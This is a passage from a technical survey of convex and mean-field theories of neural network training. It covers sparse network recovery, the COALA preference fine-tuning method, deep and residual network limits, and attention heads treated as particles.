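Once the patterns are fixed, the network's output is linear in the remaining unknowns, so methods for sparse linear problems apply. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) use one such method, iterative hard thresholding, to recover a network whose hidden weights are mostly zero. The algorithm alternates between taking a gradient step and setting all but the largest entries to zero. They prove that, with high probability, it recovers the weights of a sparse single-output network from its outputs on Gaussian inputs. The proof requires that the patterns be fully enumerated, that each be active on a sizeable fraction of the examples, and that any two differ on a sizeable fraction.

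For $s$ nonzero weights, the theorem as stated requires a condition on sets of at least $65s$ columns, and the accompanying lemma guarantees this condition only if $n^{1/4}$ exceeds $65s$. With ten nonzero weights, the lemma requires more than $10^{11}$ examples.

The experiments used far fewer examples, with random patterns that the algorithm updated during training. The comparison method, iterative magnitude pruning, trains a dense network and repeatedly removes its smallest weights. Test accuracies and running times on MNIST were:

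| Task | Neurons | Nonzero weights | Hard thresholding | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 versus 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.85% in 1.2 s | 50% in 27.8 s |
| 0 versus 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.2% in 8.4 s | 77.66% in 20.9 s |
| All ten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 88.73% in 219 s | 77.66% in 69 s |

A single pixel is almost enough to tell 0 from 1, so the first two rows are an easy test. On all ten digits, the new method was more accurate but about three times slower.

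*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) applies a sampled convex program to preference fine-tuning of language models. Preference fine-tuning adjusts a model using pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The paper's method, COALA, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a two-layer ReLU network on the model's internal features. It then freezes the network's hidden weights and fits the output weights to the preference pairs.

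On Llama-3.1-8B, COALA used 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that updates the language model itself. Automated judges compared both methods' responses with GPT-4's, correcting for length. On three datasets, COALA had win rates of 40.9%, 27.6% and 20.6%, and DPO had 40.7%, 21.8% and 18.9%. In a blind survey of 107 people covering two datasets, COALA won 39.1% and 42.7% of the time, and DPO won 28.8% and 24.8%.

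The optimality guarantee covers only the small network. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing the language model limits what the method can learn, especially if the model's features don't capture the relevant distinction or the task requires a fundamental change in how the model writes. They justify sampling patterns with Kim and Pilanci's theorem, which assumes Gaussian inputs, but a language model's features need not resemble these. The final stage is logistic regression on fixed features, which is convex even without the reformulation. The comparison with DPO therefore doesn't separate the benefit of convexity from the savings of freezing the language model.

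## What survives in deep networks and attention layers?

Networks with two or more hidden layers also have infinite-width limits, but their output is not linear in the measures on their weights, so their loss is not convex along mixtures of those measures. Some convergence theorems still hold because they do not depend on convexity. The output of a single attention layer is still linear in the measure, which is over attention heads instead of neurons.

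### Where the two-layer argument breaks

Suppose a two-layer network has no activation functions and must fit one input, $x=1$, with target 1. A neuron with hidden weight $u$ and output weight $v$ contributes $uv$, so the output is the average of $uv$ over the neurons. The network fits the target if the weight distribution has all its mass at $(u,v)=(1,1)$, all at $(-1,-1)$, or half at each.

Suppose we add a second hidden layer and set every weight between the two hidden layers to 1. Let $u$ be the incoming weight of a first-layer neuron and $v$ the output weight of a second-layer neuron. Every second-layer neuron receives the average of $u$, so the output is the average of $u$ times the average of $v$. The network still fits the target if every $u$ and $v$ is $1$, or if every one is $-1$. But if half the neurons in each layer have weight $1$ and the other half have weight $-1$, both averages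 are 0 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

We can still average two deep networks by running them side by side with no connections between them. But we have to specify which pairs of neurons are connected, and a measure on individual neurons doesn't record that. Every weight in a two-layer network belongs to one hidden neuron, whereas each of the million weights between two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons belongs to a pair.

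*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) gave an early derivation of the limit for deep networks. The main obstacle it identified is that neurons in the same layer receive signals from the same neurons below and above, so we cannot treat them as separate particles. The derivation was heuristic, but experiments supported the existence of a limit. Nguyen trained four-layer networks with 100 to 1,600 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, and the learning curves of the widest ones nearly coincided.

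### Neuronal embedding

Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, solve the problem by giving each neuron a random label that never changes. The weights are then functions of the labels. With two hidden layers, let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be random labels for the first and second. The infinitely wide network is

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_{C_2}\bigl[w_3(C_2)\,\varphi_2(H(x,C_2))\bigr],\qquad H(x,c_2)=\mathbb E_{C_1}\bigl[w_2(C_1,c_2)\,\varphi_1(w_1(C_1)\cdot x)\bigr].$$

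The middle weight $w_2$ depends on two labels because it connects two neurons. To get a finite network, we draw $n_1$ labels for the first layer and $n_2$ for the second, then evaluate the weight functions at those labels. The label space and the functions that give the initial weights are together called a neuronal embedding. Training changes the functions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ but not the distribution of the labels, so we can describe it with ordinary differential equations for these functions instead of an equation for a moving measure.

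In Pham and Nguyen (2021), *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, the authors bound the gap between a finite network's weights and this limit. Up to time $T$ and logarithmic factors, the largest gap is at most

$$e^{K(1+T^K)}\Bigl(\frac1{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}+\sqrt s\Bigr),$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the smaller width, $s$ is the step size and $K$ is a constant. The input dimension doesn't appear explicitly, but the exponential dependence on training time is at least as severe as for two-layer networks.

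### Why the middle layers collapse

Mean-field scaling causes a new problem in networks with three or more hidden layers. Suppose all initial weights are independent and all thresholds start at the same value. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives an average over the $n$ neurons below it, and by the law of large numbers this average is nearly the same for every neuron in the layer. With 10,000 neurons below and weights and activations of order 1, the averages differ by about 0.01.

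Training doesn't separate these neurons, because the error signal reaching each one is an average over the neurons above and so is also nearly the same for all. Nguyen and Pham prove that, in the limit, all neurons in such a middle layer compute the same function throughout training. With four or more hidden layers, the weights between two middle layers also shift by the same amount, so if those layers have 1,000 neurons each, the million weights between them act as a single trainable parameter.

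The collapse doesn't occur with two hidden layers, because each neuron in the last hidden layer has its own output weight. That weight multiplies the neuron's error signal, so neurons that start with the same activation can diverge. For example, if the neurons are tanh without thresholds and the initial weights have mean zero, the middle weights of a network with two hidden layers start to change immediately, whereas with three hidden layers all the gradients are zero in the limit and the network never trains.

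There are two main ways to avoid the collapse. One is maximal-update scaling, which uses larger initial weights between hidden layers so that the random differences between neurons don't average out. The other is to keep mean-field scaling and make the initial weights correlated. Nguyen and Pham prove global convergence at any depth under a condition they call bidirectional diversity, provided that training converges in a suitable sense. Roughly, the condition is that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, viewed as functions of the labels in the neighbouring layers, must be able to take any shape. Practitioners don't use the initialisation this requires.

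### Global convergence without convexity

For two hidden layers, independent initial weights are enough. Pham and Nguyen prove that the loss approaches the lowest value that any function of the input can achieve. They make the following assumptions:

- The initial first-layer weights cover the whole space.
- Combinations of first-layer neurons can approximate any square-integrable function of the input.
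- The activations in both hidden layers are smooth and bounded, like tanh, and the slope of the second is never zero.
- The weights converge, and the speed of the middle weights goes to zero uniformly over the first-layer neurons.
- Either the output weights are fixed and not all zero, or they are trained and the initial loss is below that of a network that always outputs zero.

The proof looks at the middle weights. Let $\delta(x,c_2)$ be the error signal at second-layer neuron $c_2$, which is the slope of the loss times $w_3(c_2)$ times the slope of $\varphi_2$. Then

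$$\partial_t w_2(c_1,c_2)=-\mathbb E_x\bigl[\delta(x,c_2)\,\varphi_1(w_1(c_1)\cdot x)\bigr].$$

1. At any finite time, the first-layer weights still cover the whole space. The argument is topological, as in Chizat and Bach's two-layer proof.
2. The speed of $w_2$ goes to zero for every first-layer neuron at once. The correlation between $\delta$ and $\varphi_1(u\cdot x)$ therefore goes to zero for every possible weight vector $u$, even if the final first-layer weights occupy only a few points.
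3. Combinations of these neurons can approximate any function, so a signal uncorrelated with all of them must be zero on average at each $x$.
4. Some output weights are nonzero and the slope of $\varphi_2$ is never zero, so the average slope of the loss at each $x$ is also zero.

With a convex loss, the last step means the prediction is optimal at each input. If the target is a function of the input, the theorem also covers non-convex losses whose slope is zero only where the loss is zero. So the argument depends on a rich first layer throughout training, but not on convexity in a measure.

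The uniform condition on the middle weights is hard to check in advance, and Pham and Nguyen show that training cannot reach the global optimum if the condition fails. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

A rate is available if the first layer is random and stays fixed. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, describe each second-layer neuron by its output weight $a$ and the function $h(x)$ that it receives from below. The network is then

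$$f(x)=\int a\,\varphi_2(h(x))\,\mu(da,dh),$$

which is again linear in a measure, but the measure is now on a space of functions. They prove that the training loss falls exponentially on finitely many examples.

The rate comes from the part of the kernel due to the middle weights. On the training set, this part is the entrywise product of a changing matrix, which depends on the features, and a fixed matrix $G$, which depends only on the random first layer. By a theorem of Schur, the smallest eigenvalue of the product is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ multiplied by the smallest diagonal entry of the changing matrix. Convergence is therefore fast as long as those diagonal entries don't vanish, even if the features change during training. The result covers both mean-field and maximal-update scaling of the middle layer.

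### Restoring convexity by reweighting features

Another approach recovers a convex problem in deep networks by changing variables. *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) introduced this technique, called neural feature repopulation, for networks with one hidden layer. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2019) extended it to several hidden layers in *Convex Formulation of Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks*.

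If we double a neuron's share of its layer and halve its outgoing weights, every neuron in the network still computes the same function, and the output doesn't change. We can therefore fix a large set of features and describe the network by each feature's share $p$ and, in the last hidden layer, by the product of each feature's share and output weight. The output is linear in these products. With the products fixed, the shares affect only the penalty on the weights, not the loss.

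The whole objective is convex if the penalty is. For a weight $w_{jk}$ from neuron $k$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next, Fang and colleagues consider penalties of the form

$$\text{average over }k\text{ of }\;r_2\bigl(\text{average over }j\text{ of }r_1(w_{jk})\bigr).$$

Suppose neurons $k$ and $j$ have shares $p_k$ and $p_j$. For a single connection, taking $r_1(w)=|w|$ and $r_2(z)=z^2$ gives a term proportional to $p_j^2/p_k$, which is jointly convex in the two shares. Ordinary weight decay, with $r_1(w)=w^2$ and $r_2(z)=z$, gives a term proportional to $p_j/p_k$, which is not convex. This ratio equals 1 at $(p_j,p_k)=(1,1)$ and 1.5 at $(3,2)$, but at the midpoint $(2,1.5)$ it is 1.33, above the average of 1.25.

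The required regulariser therefore differs from the usual one between hidden layers. Without any regulariser, the problem is still convex, but it reduces to fitting output weights on a fixed supply of features and doesn't determine which features the network learns. Fang and colleagues write that their result can "satisfactorily explain the practical success of deep neural networks", which goes too far. Changing the shares moves mass between distant features at once, as mixing does, and in two-layer networks convexity along mixtures doesn't prevent gradient descent from getting stuck. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that parts of their analysis are not fully rigorous.

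### Residual networks

A residual network adds a small update to its hidden state in each block, instead of replacing the state. Let the state $h$ be a list of $D$ numbers. With $L$ blocks of $M$ neurons each, block $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{i=1}^M v_{\ell,i}\;\varphi\Bigl(\frac{u_{\ell,i}\cdot h_{\ell-1}}D\Bigr).$$

Each block is a two-layer network in averaged form. As $L$ grows, the updates become infinitesimal and the state follows a differential equation in the depth $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

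$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\int v\,\varphi\Bigl(\frac{u\cdot h}D\Bigr)\,\mu_s(du,dv).$$

Each depth $s$ now has its own measure $\mu_s$, and training these measures amounts to controlling the path of $h$. The velocity of $h$ is linear in $\mu_s$, but the final state is not, because each update to $h$ changes the input to all later updates.

The simplest case has $D=1$ and no activation function. The final state is then $e^A h(0)$, where $A$ is the average of $uv$ over all depths. For $h(0)=1$ and target 4, the loss $\tfrac12(e^A-4)^2$ is convex in $A$ only when the output $e^A$ is at least 2. As a function of $A$, the loss has only one stationary point, the global minimum at $e^A=4$, so losing convexity doesn't always create spurious stationary points.

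How quickly do finite networks approach the limit? Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove that after a fixed number of gradient steps, the error is at most of order

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

The first term is the error from replacing a differential equation with $L$ steps. The second is a sampling error. Neurons in neighbouring blocks receive almost the same state, so they average out together, and the effective sample size is $LM$ instead of $M$. The factor $\sqrt D$ appears because the initial weights have a standard deviation of that order. Chizat had proved the first two terms for fixed $D$ in a 2025 companion paper. The third is new and comes from letting the state become infinitely long, where its entries behave like independent random variables.

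For $L=50$, $M=4{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000$, the three terms are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.03, up to constants. If we choose the best $L$, $M$ and $D$ for a total of $P$ parameters, the bound falls like $P^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. In experiments with 50 blocks, ten training examples and 15 gradient steps, the error in the hidden state matched the two terms that depend on $M$ and $D$. The error in the output was smaller. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the second term of the output error is $D/(LM)$ without the square root, which would improve the rate to $P^{-1/5}$. The best $M$ and $D$ would then be proportional to $L^2$.

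The theorem also requires $M$ to be at least proportional to both $D$ and $\log L$, though Chaintron and colleagues suspect this is unnecessary. More seriously, the constants grow super-exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the guarantee is practical only for very short runs. The theorem guarantees convergence to the infinite network's training dynamics, but not to a low loss.

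In *Modeling from Features*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe each neuron by its values on the training data. They prove that if the resulting flow for a residual network converges, its limit is a global minimum under suitable conditions. According to Nguyen and Pham, this residual network has a direct connection from the first layer to the second-to-last, which carries the first layer's diversity past the middle layers.

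### Attention heads as particles

Attention layers are a main component of the transformers behind modern language models. Their input is a sequence $X$ of $n$ tokens, each represented by a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. An attention head compares the last token with every token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens. With query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head gives token $i$ the score $z_i=x_i\cdot Ax_n$, where $A=K^\top Q$, and computes

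$$V\,\psi(A)(X),\qquad \psi(A)(X)=\frac{e^{z_1}x_1+\dots+e^{z_n}x_n}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}} .$$

If we average $m$ heads, we get the same structure as in a two-layer network:

$$f(X)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m V_i\,\psi(A_i)(X)=\int V\,\psi(A)(X)\,\rho(dA,dV).$$

The value matrix corresponds to the output weights, and $A$ to the hidden weights. The output is linear in $\rho$, so a loss that is convex in the output is again convex along mixtures, and gradient descent on infinitely many heads is a Wasserstein gradient flow.

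Petit and colleagues apply their escape-region argument to this layer, with either squared or cross-entropy loss. They prove that if the flow converges in $W_2$ from an initial distribution that covers the whole parameter space, its limit is a global minimum. The proof assumes that the potential of every non-optimal measure has a non-degenerate peak, as described earlier for two-layer networks, and that the tokens do not take extreme values too often. For tokens that are single numbers, a regular value is enough, because that simpler argument needs a single output weight per head and $V$ then has only one entry.

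Here $A$ is trained directly, although practitioners train its factors $Q$ and $K$ separately. The proof that the flow exists requires the derivative of a head's output with respect to its parameters to grow at most linearly with those parameters. For tokens of bounded size, the derivative with respect to $A$ is at most proportional to the size of $V$. The derivative with respect to $Q$ also contains a factor of $K$, so it can grow quadratically. Factoring $A$ also creates new stationary points. If $Q=K=0$, the gradient of the loss with respect to both is zero, even when changing $A$ would lower the loss.

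Training $A$ directly also enlarges the model. If $d=64$ and the keys have 8 dimensions, $Q$ and $K$ have 1,024 entries in total and their product has rank at most 8, whereas $A$ has 4,096 entries and can have any rank up to 64. Petit and colleagues leave the standard parameterisation to future work.

Extending the simpler argument to longer token vectors would require controlling heads with very large $A$. As $A$ grows, the softmax weights concentrate on the tokens with the highest score. Petit and colleagues prove that the head's output then converges uniformly over all directions of $A$, if the data have a bounded continuous density and finite variance. However, for one rank-one 2-by-2 matrix, they construct smooth data for which the slope, multiplied by the size of $A$, grows without bound. Their sigmoid argument requires this product to converge.

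The theorem covers one layer with a fixed context length and leaves out the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward blocks of a transformer. Petit and colleagues cite 2026 work by Barboni, de Hoop, Furuya and Peyré that combines infinitely many heads with infinite depth and proves convergence for training that starts from a small loss.

### Tokens as particles

Other mean-field work on transformers treats the tokens as the particles. There the weights are fixed, depth plays the role of time, and the measure $\nu_s$ describes the tokens of one input at depth $s$. With residual connections, each token moves according to

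$$\frac{dx}{ds}=V\;\frac{\int e^{y\cdot Ax}\,y\;\nu_s(dy)}{\int e^{y\cdot Ax}\,\nu_s(dy)} .$$

This equation describes how a trained or random network processes a long input, not how it learns. The right-hand side is a ratio of two integrals, so it is not linear in the measure. Research on how networks process inputs and research on how they learn share some techniques. For example, Petit and colleagues use estimates for interacting particles to prove that their flow exists, and Castin, Ablin, Carrillo and Peyré had also applied these estimates to infinitely deep transformers. But a result about tokens gathering into clusters as depth increases would not establish whether gradient descent finds good attention heads.
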